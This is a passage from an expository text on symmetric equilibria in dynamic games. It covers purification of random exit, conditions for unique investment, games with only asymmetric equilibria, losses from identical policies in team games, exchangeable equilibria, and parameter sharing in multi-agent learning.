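Doraszelski and Satterthwaite remove the problem by making the scrap value random. In each period every firm receives its own scrap offer, which its rival cannot see. Suppose the offer is equally likely to take any value between $15 - \varepsilon$ and $15 + \varepsilon$. A firm's best policy is then to leave if its offer is above a cutoff and otherwise stay. The firm does not randomise, but because the offer is private, its rival faces a firm that stays with some probability. The idea comes from John Harsanyi, who showed in 1973 that small private shocks to payoffs can stand in for deliberate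 randomisation. Economists call this purification.

An indifferent firm with a fixed scrap value finds every probability of staying equally good. Random scrap offers give the firm exactly one best probability. To stay more often, it has to turn down better and better offers, so each increase in the probability costs more than the last. Brouwer's theorem then applies, and the proof yields a symmetric equilibrium in cutoff policies.

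With the numbers above, the cutoff equation becomes $12.6\,\xi + 2\varepsilon\xi - 0.9\,\varepsilon\xi^3 = 12 + \varepsilon$, and the duopoly is worth $16 + \varepsilon\xi^2$ to each firm.

| Spread of offers ($\varepsilon$) | Firm leaves if offer exceeds | Probability of staying | Value of each firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18.95 | 0.895 | 20.00 |
| 1 | 15.88 | 0.942 | 16.89 |
| 0.1 | 15.09 | 0.951 | 16.09 |
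| No spread (coin tosses) | – | 0.952 | 16.00 |

As the spread shrinks, the cutoff equilibrium approaches the one with coin tosses. Doraszelski and Satterthwaite prove more generally that whenever a sequence of cutoff equilibria converges as the shocks vanish, its limit is an equilibrium of the original game, with randomised entry and exit. This closes the gap in Ericson and Pakes, whose model has a symmetric equilibrium once firms may randomise over entry and exit. With larger shocks, firms are also better off than with coin tosses, because a firm tends to leave when it has a good offer.

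The private shocks add a symmetric equilibrium without removing the asymmetric ones. With a spread of 1, there is still an equilibrium in which firm 1 stays whatever it is offered and firm 2 leaves unless its offer is below 14.44. Firm 2 then leaves with a probability of 78 percent in each period. The shocks make the symmetric solution computable, but they are no reason to expect firms to play it.

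### Making investment choices unique

Random offers smooth out the yes-or-no decision to exit. Investment is already a continuous choice, but a firm can still have two best investment levels. Suppose a firm can only build a large plant or nothing. It builds nothing if the expected gain is below some threshold and the plant if the gain is above it, and at the threshold both choices are best. Its best reply jumps there, so Brouwer's theorem no longer applies. Allowing firms to randomise would restore existence, but Doraszelski and Satterthwaite regarded randomised choices over a continuum of investment levels as far beyond what anyone could compute in 2003. They look instead for a condition on the model that rules out these jumps.

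In the most common specification, a firm that invests $x$ raises its capacity by one level with probability $\alpha x/(1+\alpha x)$, where $\alpha$ measures how effective investment is. Let $K$ be the extra value that the firm expects next period if the investment succeeds. It chooses $x$ to maximise

$$\beta K\,\frac{\alpha x}{1+\alpha x} - x.$$

Each additional unit of investment raises the probability of success by less than the one before, so the firm has a unique best choice. It is zero if $\alpha\beta K \le 1$, and otherwise $x = (\sqrt{\alpha\beta K}-1)/\alpha$. The rivals' actions and the firm's beliefs about the future affect this choice only through $K$, and $x$ changes continuously with $K$. For instance, with $\alpha = 2.375$ and $\beta = 1/1.05$, a rise in $K$ from 10 to 11 raises investment from 1.58 to 1.68.

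Doraszelski and Satterthwaite's general condition, unique investment choice admissibility, requires the two features this example relies on. First, the rivals' actions and the firm's own investment must enter the firm's expected future value separately, so that rivals change only the weight on success. Second, the marginal effect of investment $x$ on the probabilities must have the form $d/(ax^2+bx+c)$, with restrictions on the signs of $a$ and $b$. The equation for the best investment is then at most quadratic, and at most one of its roots can be a positive investment level.

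Almost all earlier applications let a firm move only one level up or down per period, but the condition also permits jumps of several levels and shocks that hit all firms at once. However, the proof needs a ceiling on investment so high that no firm would ever choose it, which excludes the realistic case of firms that are short of cash.

### Games whose only equilibria are asymmetric

Outside these assumptions, a game with symmetric primitives can have equilibria and yet no symmetric one. The exit game still has a symmetric equilibrium, but only if the firms can randomise. The same is true of two classes of two-player games in Amir, Garcia and Knauff (2010), *Symmetry-Breaking in Two-player Games via Strategic Substitutes and Diagonal Nonconcavity*. Without randomisation, all equilibria of these games are asymmetric, because the more one player does of something, the less the other wants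 to do it, and because intermediate choices are worse than extreme ones. The exit game has both properties.

Fey (2011), in *Symmetric Games With Only Asymmetric Equilibria*, constructs games that have no symmetric equilibrium even when players can randomise. In one of them, two players each choose a number between 0 and 1 and both receive the larger of the two, unless both choose exactly 1, in which case both receive nothing. If one player chooses 1 and the other chooses anything smaller, both get the maximum payoff of 1, so this is an equilibrium.

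Suppose instead that both players draw their numbers from the same probability distribution. If the distribution gives 1 positive probability, a player who chooses 1 risks getting nothing and would do better with a number very close to 1. If it gives 1 zero probability, choosing 1 guarantees the maximum payoff, and every other choice yields less. Either way, the players are not choosing best replies.

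The existence proof needs a continuous payoff, but here the payoff jumps at the single point where both players choose 1. Conflict is not the source of the problem, since the two players have identical interests. If they may choose only multiples of 0.01, the game is finite and has a symmetric equilibrium in which each player chooses 1 with probability 1/101 and 0.99 otherwise. As the grid becomes finer, both players' choices converge to 1, where the payoff drops.

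Fey also claims, mistakenly, that the game lacks even an approximate symmetric equilibrium. If both players choose 0.999, neither can gain more than 0.001 by changing. The claim does hold for Fey's other example. In that game the higher number wins, except that 1 loses to everything but 0, and both players win if one chooses 0 and the other 1. If both players use the same distribution, each has an expected payoff of at most one half, but either could win almost every time by switching to a number just below 1.

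This second game is zero-sum except at two points, and those two points are enough to rule out a symmetric equilibrium. A two-player symmetric game that is zero-sum throughout has a symmetric equilibrium whenever it has any equilibrium. If $(\sigma, \rho)$ is an equilibrium, then by symmetry so is $(\rho, \sigma)$. Equilibrium strategies in two-player zero-sum games are interchangeable, so $(\sigma, \sigma)$ is an equilibrium too. This result does not extend to games with more than two players. Xefteris (2015), in *Symmetric zero-sum games with only asymmetric equilibria*, gives counterexamples, including the three-candidate version of the Hotelling–Downs model, in which candidates compete for votes by choosing political positions.

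Continuous payoffs do not guarantee a symmetric equilibrium either. Rachmilevitch (2023), in a paper also called *Symmetric games with only asymmetric equilibria*, constructs examples with continuous payoffs but a non-compact action set, for example one that is unbounded or lacks its end points. These cases do not arise in models with finitely many states and actions, but they matter when firms choose prices or positions from a continuum, where a tiny change can win or lose an entire market.

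### Several symmetric equilibria

The existence theorem guarantees at least one symmetric equilibrium, but there may be more. Doraszelski and Satterthwaite give what they believe to be the first example in this literature of multiple symmetric equilibria. Two firms, each with ten possible capacity levels from 0 to 45 in steps of five, compete on price and invest according to the formula above. Each firm's capacity has a 3 percent chance of depreciating each period. The example has no entry or exit and satisfies the unique-investment condition, so the multiplicity can't come from entry and exit or from a failure of that condition.

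The model has two symmetric equilibria. When both firms are at the fifth capacity level, each invests 1.90 in the first equilibrium and 1.03 in the second, with success probabilities of 82 and 71 percent. When one firm is at the lowest level and the other at the sixth, the smaller firm invests 2.24 in the first equilibrium and 3.92 in the second, while the larger invests 1.57 and 1.46. Each firm plays a best reply in both equilibria, but to different expectations about its rival. The two equilibria have similar broad patterns, so it would be hard to tell from real industry data which one the firms were playing.

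The researchers found the second equilibrium by running two versions of the same algorithm that differed only in how they updated values. One computed every state's new value from the previous round's values, and the other used each new value as soon as it was available. Most earlier searches for multiple equilibria had kept one version and varied only the starting values. Doraszelski and Satterthwaite conclude that such a search can miss equilibria and make an equilibrium falsely appear unique.

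Multiple symmetric equilibria arise more simply in exit decisions. Suppose that each firm in the exit game is permanently either red or blue, and that colour doesn't affect profits. In one symmetric equilibrium, the firms ignore colour and toss their coins. In a second, firms of the same colour toss coins, but if their colours differ, the red firm leaves and the blue one stays. In a third, the blue firm leaves and the red one stays when their colours differ. All three satisfy the permutation condition, because each firm responds only to its own colour and its rival's. In the second equilibrium, when the colours differ, the blue firm is worth 28 and the red one 16.

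Maskin and Tirole's test would delete the colours from the state because they affect nobody's payoff. But if blue firms earned even slightly more than red ones, the colours would be payoff-relevant, and both colour-based equilibria would survive, because no firm's decision in either is close to a tie. In one of them, the slightly more profitable firm would leave. A symmetric equilibrium can therefore assign different roles to players whose states differ, and the states do not determine which player gets which role. Multiplicity can also come from the pricing game behind the profit function. If that game has several equilibria, each gives a different profit function and hence a different dynamic game.

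Little is known in general about when the equilibrium is unique. Doraszelski and Satterthwaite report that Haller and Lagunoff showed in 2000 that almost every game of this kind has only finitely many MPEs, though the number can still be large.

Höfer, Soner and Yılmaz (2025), in *Markov Perfect Equilibria in Discrete Finite-Player and Mean-Field Games*, obtain a stronger result for games that end on a fixed date. Each player chooses the probabilities of moving from its current state to others and incurs a cost that rises steeply with the speed of movement. Symmetric equilibria exist under conditions much like those above, including a unique best choice. In general there can be several, but there is only one if the periods are short enough.

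Shortening the period can reduce the number of symmetric equilibria, as a small example shows. Two firms both use an old technical standard, and each loses 4 if they end the period with different standards. A firm can switch to a new standard with probability $p$, at a cost of $p^2/(2h)$, where $h$ is the length of the period. If its rival switches with probability $q$, the firm's best choice is $p = 4h(2q-1)$, or the nearest value between 0 and 1. With $h = 1/2$, there are three symmetric equilibria, in which both firms switch with probability 0, 2/3 or 1. With $h$ below 1/4, switching quickly is so expensive that each firm responds only weakly to the other's expected choice in the same period, and the only equilibrium is for both to keep the old standard.

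The theorem does not cover the industry examples, because the capacity game has no final date and a firm in the exit game can leave all at once, however short the period.

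## What identical policies rule out, and what it costs

The existence theorem guarantees a symmetric equilibrium, but not a good one. In the exit game, the two firms waste the value of a monopoly partly because a common policy cannot specify which one should leave, and partly because their interests conflict. Team games isolate the loss from identical policies because all players receive the same payoff.

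### Roles by name and roles by state

A symmetric profile excludes every arrangement that works only if the players know who is who. Firm A cannot stay in a market merely because it is firm A. Ann and Bob, who share a one-lane bridge, cannot agree that Ann goes first on odd days and Bob on even days. A firm cannot expand to keep one particular rival out while tolerating another of the same size.

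Identical policies still allow much of what looks like a role, because a policy can respond to the state. A firm can treat large rivals differently from small ones. If the state records who crossed the bridge first last time, Ann and Bob can alternate under a single rule, "go first if the other did so last time", which leaves only the first crossing unsettled. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) notes that identical strategies need not produce identical behaviour, because strategies depend on the state. Identical strategies force players to act alike only when they are in the same state.

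Suppose two robots both start with a hammer. In each period, each robot either keeps its tool or exchanges it for the other kind, hammer or saw, and the team earns 1 if the robots then hold different tools. If the robots have names, they can follow different policies, so one exchanges its hammer at once and the team earns 1 in every period, which is worth 10 today if $\beta = 0.9$. The best common policy is to keep the tool if the other robot's is different and otherwise to toss a fair coin to decide whether to exchange it. Each round of tosses gives the robots different tools with probability one half, and they then keep them. The value $V$ of the starting position therefore satisfies $V = \tfrac12 \cdot 10 + \tfrac12 \cdot 0.9\,V$, so it is 9.09. The team loses 9 percent, all of it before the robots first differ. If tools did not carry over between periods, the robots would have to toss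 coins every time, and the value would be only 5.

In the industry model, investment shocks can make identical firms differ, as the coins do. If two identical firms make the same investment and each independently succeeds with probability 0.8, their capacities differ one period later in 32 percent of cases.

*Communication-Efficient Actor-Critic Methods for Homogeneous Markov Games* (2022) contains a theorem that a team with symmetric primitives can reach its optimum with one shared policy. The proof starts from an optimal joint policy in which two agents that swap states also swap actions. Such a policy exists if the agents are always in different states. But if two agents are in the same state, swapping states changes nothing, so the condition requires them to choose actions with the same probabilities. The robots with two hammers cannot do that without a loss, so the theorem needs an exception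 for agents in the same state.

### Games in which nothing tells the players apart

Requiring identical policies loses the most value when players have no individual states and no past. In a one-state team game, the requirement means that each of $n$ agents draws its action independently from the same distribution. Suppose the team earns 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. If policies can depend on agents' names, the team can always succeed, so the success rate of the best common policy is the share of the value that remains under identical policies.

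If $n$ agents must each choose a different one of $n$ actions, there are $n!$ ways to succeed, each with probability $p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n$, where $p_a$ is the probability that an agent chooses action $a$. Since these probabilities add up to 1, their product is largest when they are equal, so the best success rate is $n!/n^n$. If exactly one agent must act, and each acts with probability $p$, the success rate is $np(1-p)^{n-1}$. Its maximum, at $p = 1/n$, tends to $1/e$, about 0.37, as $n$ grows. If there are two actions and any even split counts as a success, the best policy chooses each action with probability 1/2 and succeeds with probability $\binom{n}{n/2}/2^n$.

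| What the team must achieve | 2 agents | 4 agents | 10 agents | 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All choose different actions | 0.5 | 0.094 | 0.00036 | $9 \times 10^{-43}$ |
| Exactly one acts | 0.5 | 0.422 | 0.387 | 0.370 |
| Any even split | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.246 | 0.080 |
| One particular even split or its mirror image | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.00195 | $1.6 \times 10^{-30}$ |

The games are identical for two agents but quickly diverge as more are added. Giving everyone a different action requires $n$ separate roles, and each extra agent cuts the success rate by a factor of nearly $e$. Choosing one volunteer only requires setting one agent apart from the rest. With ten agents, nobody acts in 35 percent of cases and two or more act in 26 percent, and these figures hardly change as the group grows.

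Examples with all-or-nothing payoffs overstate the usual loss from identical policies. Emmons and colleagues describe two self-driving taxis and two groups of passengers. The team earns 2 if the taxis serve different groups and 1 if both go to the same one. If each taxi chooses by a fair coin flip, the expected payoff is 1.5. *HyperMARL* (2024) analyses the same game with the payoffs halved, and proves that a shared policy without identity labels cannot reach the optimum of 1. If each agent chooses the first action with probability $\alpha$, the expected payoff is $\tfrac12 + \alpha(1-\alpha)$, which is at most 0.75.

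The game extends to $n$ agents and $n$ tasks if agents who choose the same task split a payoff of 1 equally. If every agent chooses uniformly at random, each earns $1-(1-1/n)^n$ on average, which is 0.65 for ten agents and falls toward 0.63 as $n$ grows. Ten such agents cover 6.5 tasks on average, and they cover all ten about once in 2,800 attempts.

A team can also avoid the problem by choosing an outcome that doesn't require different roles. In another example by Emmons and colleagues, ten robots earn 1 if all of them choose action $a$, and $1+\epsilon$ if exactly one chooses $b$ and the rest choose $c$. With identical policies, they can reach the second outcome with probability at most 0.387, so it is worth attempting only if its reward exceeds 2.58. Below that level, the best common policy is for everyone to choose $a$, and the team loses only $\epsilon$ by using identical policies.

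### A loss that comes from a missing type

The game in the last row of the table comes from *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kuba, Chen and colleagues, 2021). An even number $n$ of agents choose 0 or 1. The team earns 1 if the first half all choose 0 and the second half all choose 1, or the other way round, and 0 otherwise. If each agent chooses 0 with probability $\theta$, the expected payoff is $2\,\theta^{n/2}(1-\theta)^{n/2}$. This is largest at $\theta = \tfrac12$, where it equals $2/2^n$.

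Kuba and colleagues conclude that parameter sharing, or training several agents as copies of one policy, can be exponentially worse than training separate policies. The calculation is correct, but identical policies explain only part of the loss. If ten agents each toss a fair coin, they split evenly with probability 0.246, but only 2 of the 252 possible even splits earn a reward. This second factor accounts for most of the loss, and it arises because the payoff depends on which agents are on which side.

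With four agents, the rewarded combinations are $(0,0,1,1)$ and $(1,1,0,0)$. If agents 2 and 3 trade places, the first becomes $(0,1,0,1)$, which earns no reward. The game therefore lacks symmetric primitives, since some relabellings change the payoffs. It does have many symmetries, because agents within a half can trade places and so can the two halves. Combining these swaps can move any agent to any other's position. In the terminology of Emmons and colleagues, all the agents share one orbit, though they point out that players in the same orbit may not be interchangeable in arbitrary ways. Under their definition, which follows Nash, a strategy profile that respects all the symmetries of a game gives every player in an orbit the same strategy. Such a profile must therefore give all of Kuba's agents the same policy, even though swapping some of them can change the payoff.

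An agent's half affects the payoff, so it belongs in the agent's own state. With two types, one per half, the common policy "choose 0 if you are in the first half and 1 if you are in the second" earns the full payoff. The game with types also has symmetric primitives, because agents who swap names now swap halves too. In the game where any even split earns the full payoff, the same labels would help just as much, but they would only be names, since the payoff doesn't depend on them.

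### When averaging makes symmetry free

Sometimes a team loses nothing by using identical policies. *Optimal Policies for Convex Symmetric Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Their Mean-Field Limit* (Sanjari and Yüksel, 2019) gives conditions under which any list of policies for a team can be replaced by identical policies that do at least as well. Suppose two power plants must jointly supply 10 units, and each plant's cost is the square of its output. If one plant makes 8 units and the other makes 2, the total cost is 68, whichever plant makes more. Averaging the two possible assignments gives 5 units each, for a total cost of 50.

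In general, let $\gamma = (\gamma^1, \dots, \gamma^N)$ be a list of policies, each of which picks an action from what its player observes, and let $J(\gamma)$ be the team's expected cost. The argument needs two properties. First, relabelling the players must leave the cost unchanged, so that $J(\gamma_\tau) = J(\gamma)$ for every permutation $\tau$, where $\gamma_\tau$ is the permuted list. Secondly, the team must be convex in policies, which means that

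$$J(\alpha\gamma + (1-\alpha)\gamma') \le \alpha J(\gamma) + (1-\alpha) J(\gamma')$$

for any two lists and any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The averaged policy on the left takes the weighted average of the two actions that the original policies would take after the same observation. The players do not toss coins.

Now average $\gamma$ over all $N!$ permutations. Each original policy turns up equally often in every player's position, so every player ends up with the same policy, $\tfrac1N \sum_k \gamma^k$. By convexity and then by symmetry,

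$$J\Big(\frac{1}{N!}\sum_\tau \gamma_\tau\Big) \;\le\; \frac{1}{N!}\sum_\tau J(\gamma_\tau) \;=\; J(\gamma).$$

Since $\gamma$ was arbitrary, it can be the best list of all, so a team with both properties loses nothing by using identical policies.

The first property holds if the players face interchangeable random shocks and form their observations in the same way, with independent noise. Convexity is more demanding because the average of two actions must also be a possible action, which rules out yes-or-no choices. Replacing these choices with probabilities does not help. If the two taxis drive to work with probabilities $p$ and $q$, they serve both groups with probability $p(1-q) + q(1-p)$, which is 1 at $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ but only one half at the midpoint. The expected payoff is linear in each taxi's own probability, but not in the two together.

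Even with divisible actions, convexity fails if specialists do better than generalists. *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* (Amir, Bettini and Prorok, 2025) studies $N$ agents who each divide one unit of effort among $M$ tasks. One function turns the agents' efforts on a task into a score for that task, and another combines the scores into the team's reward, which never falls when a score rises. If a task's score never falls when the same total effort is spread more evenly among agents (the function is Schur-concave), identical allocations can achieve the highest possible reward. The argument is again averaging, since giving every agent the team's average allocation keeps the total effort on each task and spreads it evenly. If the score strictly rises when effort is more concentrated, and the reward strictly rises with every score, the best identical allocations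 earn less than the best allocations overall, unless every best identical allocation puts all effort on a single task.

For example, suppose the reward is the average of the task scores and there are at least as many agents as tasks. If a task's score is the average effort on it, identical allocations are as good as any. If the score is the largest effort by any one agent, specialists can bring every score to 1, while identical agents who divide their effort evenly among five tasks reach only 0.2 on each. With $M$ tasks the loss is $(M-1)/M$, or 80 percent for five tasks.

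The loss from requiring identical allocations also depends on whether agents can divide their effort. Suppose ten agents work on five tasks, each task's score is the average effort spent on it, and the reward is the lowest score. If agents can divide their effort, identical allocations reach the optimum of 0.2. If each agent must pick a single task, assigning two agents to each task still gives 0.2, but having all ten pick the same task gives zero. Amir and colleagues compare identical allocations, not identical policies that randomise, which would recover part of that loss because agents could end up on different tasks.

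Convexity can also fail because of what players observe. For a team in which nobody's action affects what anyone else observes, Sanjari and Yüksel need only a cost that is convex in the actions. If actions do affect others' observations, players may want to use them as signals, and averaging two signalling policies can destroy the signal. Suppose one player sees whether a valve is open and can show a colleague only a number. Showing $+1$ for open and $-1$ for closed works, and so does the reverse code if the colleague reads it accordingly. The average of the two codes always shows 0 and conveys nothing. Hans Witsenhausen's 1968 counterexample has linear dynamics, quadratic costs and normally distributed noise, ordinarily the easiest case in control theory, but it is not convex for this kind of reason. A problem can remain convex if every player whose information depends on a colleague's action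 also knows whatever the colleague knew, because then there is nothing to signal.

### Symmetry without independence

In teams that are not convex, the team can draw one of the permuted lists $\gamma_\tau$ at random and follow it, instead of averaging the actions. Every such list has the same cost, so the random choice has that cost too. Sanjari, Saldi and Yüksel (2024), in *Decentralized Exchangeable Stochastic Dynamic Teams in Continuous-time, their Mean-Field Limits*, use this construction to prove that, under standard continuity conditions, a finite team with symmetric primitives has an optimum with exchangeable joint behaviour. Here "exchangeable" means that the probability distribution over everyone's behaviour stays the same when the players are relabelled, whereas in the permutation condition it described how one policy responds to rivals who trade states.

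The ten agents who must all choose different actions can always succeed if ten cards numbered 1 to 10 are shuffled and dealt one to each agent, and everyone takes the action on its card. Every assignment of cards to agents is equally likely, so the joint behaviour is exchangeable. If the agents instead draw their actions independently from a common distribution, they succeed with probability at most about 0.00036. The entire loss therefore comes from requiring the agents to randomise independently, not from symmetry alone.

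Two agents who must take opposite actions can coordinate by flipping one shared coin. On heads, the first goes left and the second goes right, and on tails they do the reverse. Identical policies that randomize independently cannot reproduce this. If each agent goes left with probability $p$, both go left with probability $p^2$ and both go right with probability $(1-p)^2$, and these cannot both be zero.

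A signal that both agents see, such as the weather, does not help either if they apply the same policy to it. Given a signal $z$, each independently goes left with some probability $p(z)$, so they act alike with probability $p(z)^2 + (1-p(z))^2$, which is at least one half. The coin works because it gives the two agents different information. A signal that all players see is called common randomness, and identical policies can use it only to make players act more alike. For a finite team, Sanjari and colleagues therefore distinguish three sets of behaviour, each strictly larger than the last: independent identical policies, identical policies with common randomness, and exchangeable joint behaviour.

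In a team, common randomness does not raise the best payoff that identical policies can achieve. The payoff with a public signal is an average over the signal's values, so the players do at least as well by always behaving as they would after the best value. Dealing the agents cards from a shuffled deck does raise it, but somebody has to run the deck and give each agent a separate instruction. This assigns roles to agents by name after the shuffle, which identical policies were meant to avoid.

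### Large populations

Dealing out instructions has less advantage over independent coin tosses as the pool of players grows. *Exchangeable Equilibria, Part I* (Stein, Ozdaglar and Parrilo, 2014) describes two players who each take one sealed envelope from a pile of $N$ and follow the instruction inside. If half of the envelopes contain "left" and half contain "right", the players receive different instructions with probability $N/(2(N-1))$. This probability is 1 with two envelopes, 0.667 with four, 0.556 with ten and 0.505 with a hundred. If the players tossed fair coins instead, it would be 0.5.

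By de Finetti's theorem, an infinite sequence of random actions $X_1, X_2, \dots$ is exchangeable if and only if it can be generated by drawing a distribution $\Theta$ over actions at random and then drawing each player's action independently from $\Theta$. Any exchangeable joint behaviour of infinitely many players is therefore the behaviour of players who follow identical policies after a common signal. The signal is necessary because exchangeable actions need not be independent. For example, if all drivers keep to the left with probability one half and otherwise all keep to the right, their behaviour is exchangeable in a population of any size, but they do not choose independently.

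Sanjari and colleagues use de Finetti's theorem to show that an infinite team can play optimally with every member independently using the same policy. A finite team has an exchangeable optimum, and as the team grows, its best payoff approaches the best that infinitely exchangeable behaviour can achieve. By the theorem, such behaviour is a mixture of identical independent policies. The expected payoff of a mixture is the average of its parts' payoffs, so at least one part does as well as the whole and is therefore optimal for the infinite team. The same policy is nearly optimal for a large finite team, with an error that vanishes as the team grows, although the theorem gives no rate.

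These results require a payoff that depends on the other players only through their distribution over states and actions, and that varies continuously with it. Suppose a team earns $1 - 4(x - \tfrac12)^2$, where $x$ is the share of agents who choose 0. If $n$ agents each flip a fair coin, they earn $1 - 1/n$ on average, so ten agents lose 10 percent of the maximum payoff and a hundred lose 1 percent. If the team instead earns 1 only when $x$ is exactly one half, and 0 otherwise, the payoff is discontinuous there, and the loss grows from 75 percent for ten agents to 92 percent for a hundred. The results also don't cover choosing a single volunteer, because one agent in a million barely changes the distribution of actions but changes the payoff from 0 to 1.

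Sanjari, Saldi and colleagues (2025), in *Decentralized Detection with Many Sensors*, apply the same method to sensors that each send a short message about a noisy measurement to a fusion centre, which then decides between two hypotheses. With finitely many sensors, they prove that an optimal exchangeable design exists, but not that all the sensors can use the same rule. With infinitely many, an identical independent rule is optimal if designs are ranked by how fast the probability of error falls as sensors are added. They also cite John Tsitsiklis's result that, with $M > 2$ hypotheses, it is optimal in the limit of many sensors to divide them into $M(M-1)/2$ groups, each with its own rule. Identical sensors can therefore have different rules however many sensors there are, but the number of rules does not grow with the number of sensors.

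### Exchangeable equilibria

Outside team games, players follow a coin or a deck of cards only if doing so is in their interest. Game theorists call a distribution of recommendations a correlated equilibrium if no player gains by disobeying their own recommendation when the others obey theirs. Stein and colleagues define an exchangeable equilibrium of a symmetric two-player game as a correlated equilibrium in which the players' actions are independent draws from the same distribution once a hidden variable is fixed. The players may observe a common world, as long as they observe it and respond to it in the same way.

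Stein and colleagues' motivating example is a game in which two players each announce "My name is Alice" or "My name is Bob", and both earn 1 if the announcements differ. Using a shared coin to decide who says which name is a correlated equilibrium and earns 1. They argue that this is not a reasonable prediction for two strangers drawn from a conference of game theorists who are all called Alice. If the participants are interchangeable, the announcements of any two must differ with certainty. That is impossible with three participants, because there are only two announcements and at least two people must make the same one. Separate fair coins work for any number of participants. The only exchangeable equilibrium of this game is for each player to toss a fair coin, which earns one half. When each player has two actions, every exchangeable equilibrium is a mixture of symmetric Nash equilibria.

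With three actions they can be something new. In one of Stein and colleagues' examples, the row player's payoffs are

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 1 \\ 2 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the column player's are the mirror image. No symmetric Nash equilibrium pays more than 1. A shared coin that sends one player to action 1 and the other to action 2 pays 2 to one and 1 to the other, an average of 1.5.

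The exchangeable equilibrium in between uses a hidden state, which is "two" with probability 5/7 and "three" with probability 2/7. Each player independently receives a recommendation, which is the action matching the state with probability 7/8 and action 1 with probability 1/8. A player told to choose action 2 knows the state and expects 9/8 from obeying, more than from either alternative. A player told to choose action 3 also knows the state and expects 1 from obeying, compared with 7/8 from action 1. A player told to choose action 1 has learned nothing about the state and expects 7/8 from obeying, the same as from action 2. Nobody gains by disobeying, and the average payoff is 17/16. The two players treat their information identically, and they do better than in any symmetric Nash equilibrium because that information is imperfect. If both always knew the state, they would play a symmetric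 Nash equilibrium in each state.

Exchangeable equilibria also do not depend on the exact number of players. Suppose that $N$ people each choose one of two restaurants and want to avoid the crowd. A device that picks an even split at random and tells everyone where to go is a correlated equilibrium, but it requires $N$ as an input. The only exchangeable equilibrium that holds for every $N$ is for each person to toss a fair coin.

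The case for exchangeable equilibria depends on the players not knowing each other. Stein and colleagues accept that if Alice and Bob know each other's names, they can earn 1 by announcing them truthfully. Two Alices who are friends might also earn 1 if both know that only one of them has the middle name Roberta.

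## Deviating alone or together: equilibrium and the best common policy

A team whose members must all use the same policy can choose the one that gives the highest payoff when everyone uses it. When players have their own interests, that policy is usually not an equilibrium, because a player could get a higher payoff by deviating alone.

### Two solutions to one game

Let $J(p, q)$ be the payoff of a player who uses policy $p$ while all the others use $q$. A policy $p^*$ gives a symmetric equilibrium if

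$$J(p^*, p^*) \ge J(p, p^*) \quad \text{for every } p.$$

The best common policy instead maximises $J(p, p)$, the payoff when every player adopts $p$. In the equilibrium condition, only one player changes its policy. In a stochastic game, $p$ and $q$ are complete policies and the payoff also depends on the initial joint state, and an MPE must satisfy the inequality from every such state. The best common policy is well defined only if the players start on equal terms, for instance in the same state, because a large firm and a small one may prefer different common policies.

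Cournot's model of competition shows how far apart the two solutions can be. Each of $N$ firms chooses how much to produce, production costs nothing, and the price is $12 - Q$, where $Q$ is total output. A firm that produces $p$ while each of the others produces $q$ earns

$$J(p, q) = p\,\big(12 - p - (N-1)\,q\big).$$

With two firms, the best reply to a rival's output of $q$ is $(12 - q)/2$, which equals $q$ when $q = 4$. In equilibrium each firm therefore produces 4 and earns 16. If both must produce the same amount, they maximise $q(12 - 2q)$, produce 3 each and earn 18. But when one firm produces 3, the other's best reply is 4.5, which earns it 20.25 and leaves its rival with 13.5.

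For any number of firms, the equilibrium output is $12/(N+1)$ per firm and the best common output is $6/N$.

| Firms | Equilibrium: output, profit | Best common policy: output, profit | Best lone deviation from the common policy: output, profit | Profit left to each other firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4, 16 | 3, 18 | 4.5, 20.25 | 13.5 |
| 5 | 2, 4 | 1.2, 7.2 | 3.6, 12.96 | 4.32 |
| 10 | 1.09, 1.19 | 0.6, 3.6 | 3.3, 10.89 | 1.98 |

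As the number of firms grows, equilibrium profit falls relative to profit under the best common policy, and each firm has a stronger incentive to deviate from that policy. With ten firms, each earns three times as much under the common policy as in equilibrium, and a firm that deviates alone can triple its profit again.

### Which solution a learner finds

Suppose that two firms use a single policy, the number $q$, and a program improves it in small steps. Two derivatives matter. $J_1$ is the effect on a firm's profit of raising its own output, and $J_2$ is the effect of raising its rival's. At a common output of $q$, they are $J_1 = 12 - 3q$ and $J_2 = -q$. When both outputs move together, profit changes at the rate

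$$\frac{d}{dq} J(q, q) = J_1 + J_2 = 12 - 4q.$$

A program that follows $J_1$ stops at 4, the equilibrium, while one that follows $J_1 + J_2$ stops at 3, the best common policy. If the first program starts at 3, where $J_1$ is 3, and takes steps of $J_1/10$, output rises to 3.3, then 3.51, and on towards 4. Each firm's profit falls from 18 towards 16 along the way. Every step changes both outputs, but the program computes its direction as if only one would change.

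Parameter sharing among learning agents has the same property if each agent learns from its own reward. The usual method, a policy gradient, makes an agent's actions more likely when they precede high rewards. It multiplies the gradient of the log-probability of each agent's actions by that agent's return, then averages over agents. *Calibration of Shared Equilibria in General Sum Partially Observable Markov Games* (Vadori, Ganesh and colleagues, 2020) proves that this average is the gradient of $J$ in its first argument, $J_1$. It omits the derivative in the second argument, $J_2$, which comes from the effect of the other copies' actions on an agent's return. If each agent instead learns from the group's total reward, the sum over agents includes those effects and equals $N(J_1 + J_2)$, so training moves towards the best common policy.

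Because a single set of parameters controls every player, a program that differentiates the payoff directly can accidentally follow both derivatives. *Solving Infinite-Player Games with Player-to-Strategy Networks* (2025) avoids this by writing the payoff as a function of two copies of the strategies, one for the deviating player and one for everyone else, differentiating only with respect to the deviator's copy, and then setting the two copies equal.

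Vadori and colleagues call the resulting solution a shared equilibrium. Their agents can have different types, such as merchants with different tolerances for holding stock, and the shared policy takes the type as an input. A policy is a shared equilibrium if a randomly chosen agent, before learning its identity, would not gain by switching to another policy while the others keep it. Vadori and colleagues compare this to submitting a chess program before a coin toss decides who plays white, so the program must be good with either colour.

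Their convergence theorem requires the game to have a bounded measure of skill. If everyone plays one policy and a single agent would gain more than some margin by switching to another, the second policy's skill must be higher by at least a fixed amount. Because skill is bounded, such improvements must eventually end. The Cournot game has no such measure. If both firms produce 1, a firm that switches to 9 raises its profit from 10 to 18. If both produce 9, the price is zero, and a firm that switches to 1 raises its profit from 0 to 2. Producing 9 would need higher skill than producing 1, and also lower. Small steps do converge to 4 in this game, so the failure to converge comes from large jumps.

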